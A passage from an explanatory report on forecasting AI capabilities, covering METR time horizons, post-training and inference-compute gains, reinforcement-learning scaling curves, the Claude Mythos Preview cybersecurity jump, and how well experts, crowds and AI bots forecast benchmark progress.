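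He compares these with horizons estimated from the ECI. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon tended to double with about every five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that relied partly on METR's trend, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

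Some of the gap was to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human times are for people new to the project. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged, including that a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

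Time horizons at high success rates are also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose one job in ten fails whatever the model does, say because the request made no sense. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model then has to complete 89% of the remaining jobs. With Claude Opus 4.5's shallow curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to less than a third of its length. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such failures, but its size is uncertain.

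A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If real work followed the benchmark trend with a delay, it would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years. Naam replies that real work doesn't follow that trend, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's figures support him on this, but they also show faster progress by another measure. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relates. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. One can fit METR's curve through each pair of results by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

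| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This calculation is crude, because each curve has only two points and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks it used. Still, it suggests how both sides can be right. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On real work, then, horizons at different success rates have grown at different paces, so a forecast for one can't be used for another.

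According to the same news report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, by the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should double in under four months. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress. The rates also differ by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could shift the average considerably.

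METR has been looking for measures closer to real research. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six AI models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed. The AI models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the two best models cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%. The test gives partial credit for any improvement, whereas METR's usual tasks are mostly scored as success or failure.

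Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that depend on judgment for the November update. One asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters therefore have no trend to extend yet for designing tests. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks continued at its exponential pace in the same update.

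## How post-training, tools and extra computation change what a model can do

A developer can predict its next model's score after pretraining exactly and still greatly underestimate the finished system's score. Reinforcement learning, tools and extra computation when the model answers can each raise the score without changing the pretraining compute the forecast was based on.

### Gains expressed as training compute

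Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress, so it is hard to say which addition matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

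1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. On question answering, the comparison was with a model trained with seven times as much compute as Toolformer.

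Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5, and some were above 20:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
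| A program that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Training on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | Unchanged |

On the illustrative test used earlier, a model with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scores 47%. A gain of 5 would raise the finished system's score to about 64%, and a gain of 20 would raise it to about 75%. A forecast of 47% would therefore be correct for the pretrained model but of little use to someone preparing for the finished system.

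Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on other people's published results for models from 2023 and earlier, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Many are lower bounds, because they could establish only that an improved model had beaten some larger one. Forecasters can't simply multiply the gains together, since nobody had measured how much a full set of improvements adds. Some gains also depend on scale. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, so a gain measured on this year's model may understate the gain for next year's.

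The InstructGPT row shows how uneven the gains from post-training can be. More pretraining compute tends to help a little with most tasks, while post-training can greatly improve one skill without changing another. A single figure for "the effect of post-training" would hide these differences, which matter most when forecasting specific abilities.

### More attempts and longer work

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model try again. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

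$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 5%, a model could score 5% on a test that counts single attempts and 56% on one that counts a success if any of 16 attempts works. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one model, lists about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Most count single attempts, but OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16.

The formula exaggerates the benefit when a model keeps failing for the same reason. Developers also need a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if a program can run the answer and check it, as with code. Otherwise, they can have the model answer many times and submit the most common answer, but this works only if the model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers.

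A model can also spend more computation on one long attempt, so a limit on that computation affects its score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that outside testers found the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks was still improving when it reached its token limit. Those results are therefore a lower bound on its capability.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed such limits can be. ExploitBench, a test with 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, allows each model 300 turns. In one version, the testing program also urges a model to continue if it stops early. Mythos Preview gained full control of the target in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same testing program. But one other model did so in two cases when it ran inside its own proprietary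 software. A forecaster who saw only that model's score of zero with the common testing program would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

So a model's capability depends partly on how much its users spend to run it. The developer fixes the pretraining compute before training begins, but users can keep raising their spending after the model's release. To forecast what people will do with the next model, one has to predict the price of running it as well as the abilities it gains from training.

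### The S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that it took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that reasons at length before answering. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1 and o3. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, forecasters need a formula for its effect, like the ones they have for pretraining.

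Khatri and colleagues propose this one:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute *C*, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share before it. *A* is the ceiling that performance approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been achieved, and *B* sets how steeply performance climbs around that point. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off is a natural choice, and the researchers found that it gave more stable fits than a power law.

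They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion weights learning to solve mathematics problems, and measured compute in GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour). Every 100 training steps, they tested the model 16 times on each of 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the earliest part because it made the fit unstable, and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In both cases, the later results followed the curve closely.

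That forecast extrapolates two to three times in compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. It also covers the rest of a run already under way. Near the performance ceiling, doubling compute may change little, so even a poor formula can look accurate.

An example shows how much the choice of formula can matter further out. Suppose that performance starts at 25%, the ceiling is 61%, *B* is 1 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is 5,000 GPU-hours. The curve gives 49% at 10,000 GPU-hours and 58% at 50,000. One could instead draw a straight line through those two points against the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling adds the same amount for ever:

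| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 59% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 74% |

The two forecasts barely differ after compute doubles but are 13 points apart after it increases twentyfold. The choice between the formulas is still open. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both fit its training runs very well, because the levelling-off appears only late, beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Its extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores but varied more for coding and planning.

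The ceiling depends on the training method, too. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches disturb training. When Khatri and colleagues made both programs use more precise numbers in the network's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A developer who had fitted the curve before this fix would have predicted a ceiling nine points too low, and could not have detected the error from the earlier data. Some methods that were ahead at small scale also fell behind at large scale.

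Even a well-fitted curve applies only to one model trained on one set of data. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the larger model in these experiments matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics and code together, the S-shape held for each subject separately. The shape may well carry over to the next model, but a forecaster would have to estimate the constants again. The formula also predicts performance only on problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it does not directly help forecast an ability that the developer did not train for, or says it did not train for.

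### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview's cyber ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model is good at attacking software. Such an attack requires finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to make the program do something its owner never allowed.

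In their account of the tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compare it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The system card and Cheng and colleagues add two further comparisons:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Write working exploits for weaknesses in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
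| Take complete control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: exploit 898 known weaknesses, two hours each | 15 | 157 |
| CyberGym: reproduce known weaknesses from a description | 67% | 83% |

On CyberGym the failure rate halved, which is a good but unremarkable step, while the exploit counts rose at least tenfold. An exploit usually needs several things to go right in sequence, so strict scoring could explain part of the difference, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic, but probably not all of it. The system card describes the Firefox test as 250 trials, so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%. If an exploit took ten independent steps, going from 1% to 72% would mean that success on each step had risen from 63% to 97%, which is still a large improvement in the underlying skill.

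The count of 181 Firefox successes also makes the ability look broader than it was. Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two weaknesses, whichever weakness the model had started from. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four different weaknesses, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Epoch AI combined the fifteen or so cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of those tests measure how well models write exploits, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have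 found many of them with the same budget. A forecaster who counted vulnerabilities found would therefore be measuring spending as well as ability. In curl, networking software that has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model independently, also called it a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

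### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing software. If they are right, this is a clear case of learning opacity, because the developer chose a general training programme and it produced a specific dangerous ability.

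But an obvious alternative is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on security tasks. Attacks suit this method unusually well because a program can check whether an attack worked, there is almost unlimited open-source software to practise on, and a company that already trains models to write code has most of the tools it needs. Safety teams also build tests of this skill, which a developer could turn into training tasks. Sudden large gains in one skill have often come from this sort of targeted training.

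The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs, that might carry over to exploits. Anthropic says little about which tasks it used. In describing the training, it mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". A reader can't tell from this whether the training included security tasks.

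Mythos Preview's place on the overall trend gives some indirect evidence. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based mostly on internal tests. It fits one straight line to its record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date. The 4.3 comes from a second line fitted to only two models, and few of the tests were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic therefore concludes that the trend bent upward but does not claim to know whether the steeper trend will continue.

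Anthropic later put the model 5.8 points above the trend line for its predecessors, which rose by about 13.6 points a year. This places the model roughly five months ahead of trend in general ability, compared with Epoch's estimate of seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity jump isn't clearly larger than the general one, although the two indices use different tests and the intervals are wide. This fits general improvement better than it fits a cybersecurity ability trained in isolation. It doesn't rule out targeted training, since the general index may also include tests of code and security.

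A third possibility is that the model was larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, points out that Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was almost exactly on the old line, and infers that Mythos Preview was above it because of its extra size. This is plausible for general ability. The comparison is unreliable for cyber ability, because Anthropic says it experimented during Opus 4.7's training with ways to reduce that model's cyber skills in particular. The company can evidently target this skill in training, at least to lower it.

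Size alone also fails to explain the gap between two versions of Mythos Preview in Epoch AI's review. The first version, used in many early comparisons, was about as good at these tests as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the two are the same size, as one would expect of two checkpoints of one model, then later training made a large difference. Epoch's figures don't show whether that training involved security tasks.

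Anthropic interviewed the people involved and is confident that the gains it could identify behind the general jump came from advances in human research, made without significant help from AI. It gave external reviewers more details but says they are too sensitive to publish, so the obstacle for outsiders here is secrecy.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic itself was surprised. In March it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. Early signs during the new model's training suggested very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic arranged a 24-hour safety review before staff began to use it widely on 24 February. Because those signs concerned general ability, they don't show whether Anthropic expected the exploits or discovered them in testing.

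Outsiders therefore cannot tell from this case whether nobody could have foreseen the jump or whether the people who could have foreseen it kept the relevant facts to themselves. The training record could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the record would contain | Why outsiders missed the jump |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Exploit scores that rise while the model trains on ordinary coding and reasoning, with no security tasks | Mostly learning opacity |
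| Targeted training | Security tasks, and exploit scores that rise soon after they begin | Mostly secrecy |
| Larger size | Smaller models, trained in the same way, whose scores point towards the large one's | Secrecy about the model's size and the smaller runs |

More than one row could be true. Even if Anthropic trained the skill deliberately, it might not have known how much the skill would improve, because an S-shaped curve fitted early in a training run can give a badly wrong estimate of where performance will level off.

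Later models give a little evidence about what kind of jump it was. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and by September it was calling Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1 the company's strongest models overall in cybersecurity. A forecast that extended the steepest line from April would have overestimated Mythos 5, but one that kept to the old line would have been months behind.

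## Forecasts by experts, crowds and AI systems

A human forecaster can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a rumour about a very large training run. Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021, and the outcomes of many are now known.

### How to score a probability

Researchers collect forecasts of AI capabilities in several ways. The platform Metaculus lets anyone answer its questions and combines the answers into a community forecast. Hypermind, another platform, pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. Other projects recruit AI experts or "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records across many subjects.

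The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p*, the penalty is

$$B = (p-o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Du and colleagues' version adds up the squared errors for every option, which doubles the figure on a yes-or-no question.) Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 every time.

For an example, take a survey about 2025 by the AI Digest, a website. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The 421 participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

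| Type of risk | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Models acting on their own | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

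Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability of *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected penalty is then

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only if the forecaster says exactly *q*. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the evidence perfectly. Opacity may make the second term larger because it leaves people with less evidence, but it doesn't explain the first.

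### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, and give probabilities for the whole range of possible scores. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

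| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected a little over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly high. Models reached that score three years early, on the day the first question closed. The results for both MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the forecasts.

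Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. This may account for part of the miss on MMLU, but it doesn't account for the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety faced no such limit and put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

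Some evidence supported a wider range. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Early scores on a new benchmark come from the few models and methods that people have tried, so they can be a poor guide to what is already possible.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two models already published at the time would give 74.2%.

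Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, and their effects were plausibly about as large as he had guessed, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He worked from published papers, without knowing what the networks had learned. His forecasts covered only two questions, but they suggest that a good part of the first year's surprise was avoidable.

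### The odds for an olympiad gold medal

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI systems achieved:

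| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier penalties for the olympiad are 0.95 and 0.84, so the two groups look about equally wrong. With the logarithmic penalty, −ln *p*, they are 3.8 and 2.5. The expert forecast was almost four times as high as the other, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for unlikely events. A forecaster can therefore have a low Brier score over many questions despite very poor estimates of rare events.

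Some of the error came from not knowing what existing models could already do. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva, the Google model that scored the 50.3%, came out at about that time, and Steinhardt concludes that they had failed to anticipate it. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva.

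The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or a rule that extends the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which these rules work well, so the comparison is weaker evidence against forecasts on AI questions than it seems.

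### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

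That result reached a five-year forecast almost immediately, but a reader noted that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one of them solved five or more. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so this calculation overstates the role of luck, and GPT-5.2 was probably a real improvement. Still, a forecast of the *best* score on a small test should allow for some lucky results and be higher than a typical leading model's ability would suggest.

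In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

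The median expert predicted that AI systems would reach a time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027 even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, 196.5 days. The experts either expected progress to slow a great deal or had not done this calculation.

The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take much longer to score. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects it in 2050. Under the panel's definition, an AGI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

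The meaning of the panelists' numbers can also be unclear. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, observed that one question asked people to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, but the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. A person can be sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress without believing that rapid progress is 30% likely.

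### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The AI Digest survey attracted a different group. Most participants who worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all participants expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
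|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The survey's starting values soon went out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%, and the organisers updated the figures a few weeks later. Many participants therefore had to predict smaller gains than the starting values in the table suggest.

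The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI infers from the reasons people gave that some had ignored the existing trend, and that others had wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking skills. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because people reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once models start to make progress on a benchmark.

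Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, so the results don't show that optimists about AI are better forecasters. The group was also less successful at predicting wider effects than benchmarks. The participants predicted annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

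### AI 2027 and forecasts that came too early

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over programming, then research, and then become superintelligent during 2027. It's reasonable to grade it as a forecast, because its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began, according to co-writer Eli Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

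The writers graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
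| Coding time horizon | Pace in the published graph | 0.66 times that pace |

The graph used for the last row contained an error. Against the corrected trajectory, the time horizon was almost exactly on pace, at 1.04. The overall figure of 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of the predictions were about compute, which mostly grew on schedule.

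At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, would instead come after 32 months, in late 2027. Events it placed at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this, it places the scenario's 2027 events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

At the pace *AI 2027* describes, the 80% time horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. That is about 35 times the expert panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview reached three hours in May, which was already close to the panel's year-end forecast. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks from there, but METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time is nearly three months.

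Other forecasters expected advances much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades public statements, gives a grade of mostly false to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Aidan McLaughlin, an AI researcher who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no o-series model solved one.

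A year later, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog counts this as another underestimate, assuming mathematicians accept the AI's proof.

People who volunteer bold predictions in public are not a representative sample of forecasters, so these premature predictions aren't directly comparable with the survey medians. When organised forecasts of benchmark scores have been wrong, they have mostly been too low. The forecasts that expected progress too soon were mostly about broader changes, such as AI that can do everything a person can or that speeds up its own development.

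### How much of the error is due to opacity

A forecaster who believes that training is opaque should give wide ranges. If nobody can tell what the next model will do, the range for the MATH score a year from now should include both 10% and 50%. In 2021 the forecasters gave narrow ranges, and the result was far above them. This overconfidence is the first term in the formula for the expected penalty, and people can correct it. Steinhardt's ranges the next year contained both results.

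Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten doubt that the forecasts were biased. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, so a dozen underestimates between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one piece of bad luck. On this view, forecasters should expect their errors to even out later. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened, adjust a little, and distrust big theories. But in AI, the big theory that more compute reliably brings more ability may have been the better guide. The benchmark misses come from too few generations of models to decide between these views.

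Secrecy explains some of the errors more directly, because forecasters lacked information that others had. Minerva's score depended on Google's decision to train a model on a great deal of mathematical text, which outsiders could not have known about. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament commented under Steinhardt's second report that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. The AI Futures Project had a similar problem when grading its own forecasts. Its best guess was that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but it was extremely unsure.

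Unclear questions cause errors too. In 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, against the 69.6% that Steinhardt had counted in June. Readers disagreed about whether the higher score would qualify, because the original question's writers had ruled out calculators but the wording on Metaculus didn't mention them. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she had decided this prediction was clearly wrong, then found on checking that the case was more ambiguous.

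None of these forecasters had the developers' records, so their misses can't show that opaque training makes capabilities unpredictable. The successes also show little about opacity, because the 2025 survey covered benchmarks where scores were already rising.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and sport. Developers usually build them around a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that makes the model search for evidence, divide the question into parts and combine several estimates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one such system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster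 5% to 10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right.

The longest series of scored comparisons comes from Metaculus, which matches a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
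|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the latest results, published on 1 December 2026, is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still did better than every bot. The series also shows that trend lines can mislead, since anyone extending the first four results would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

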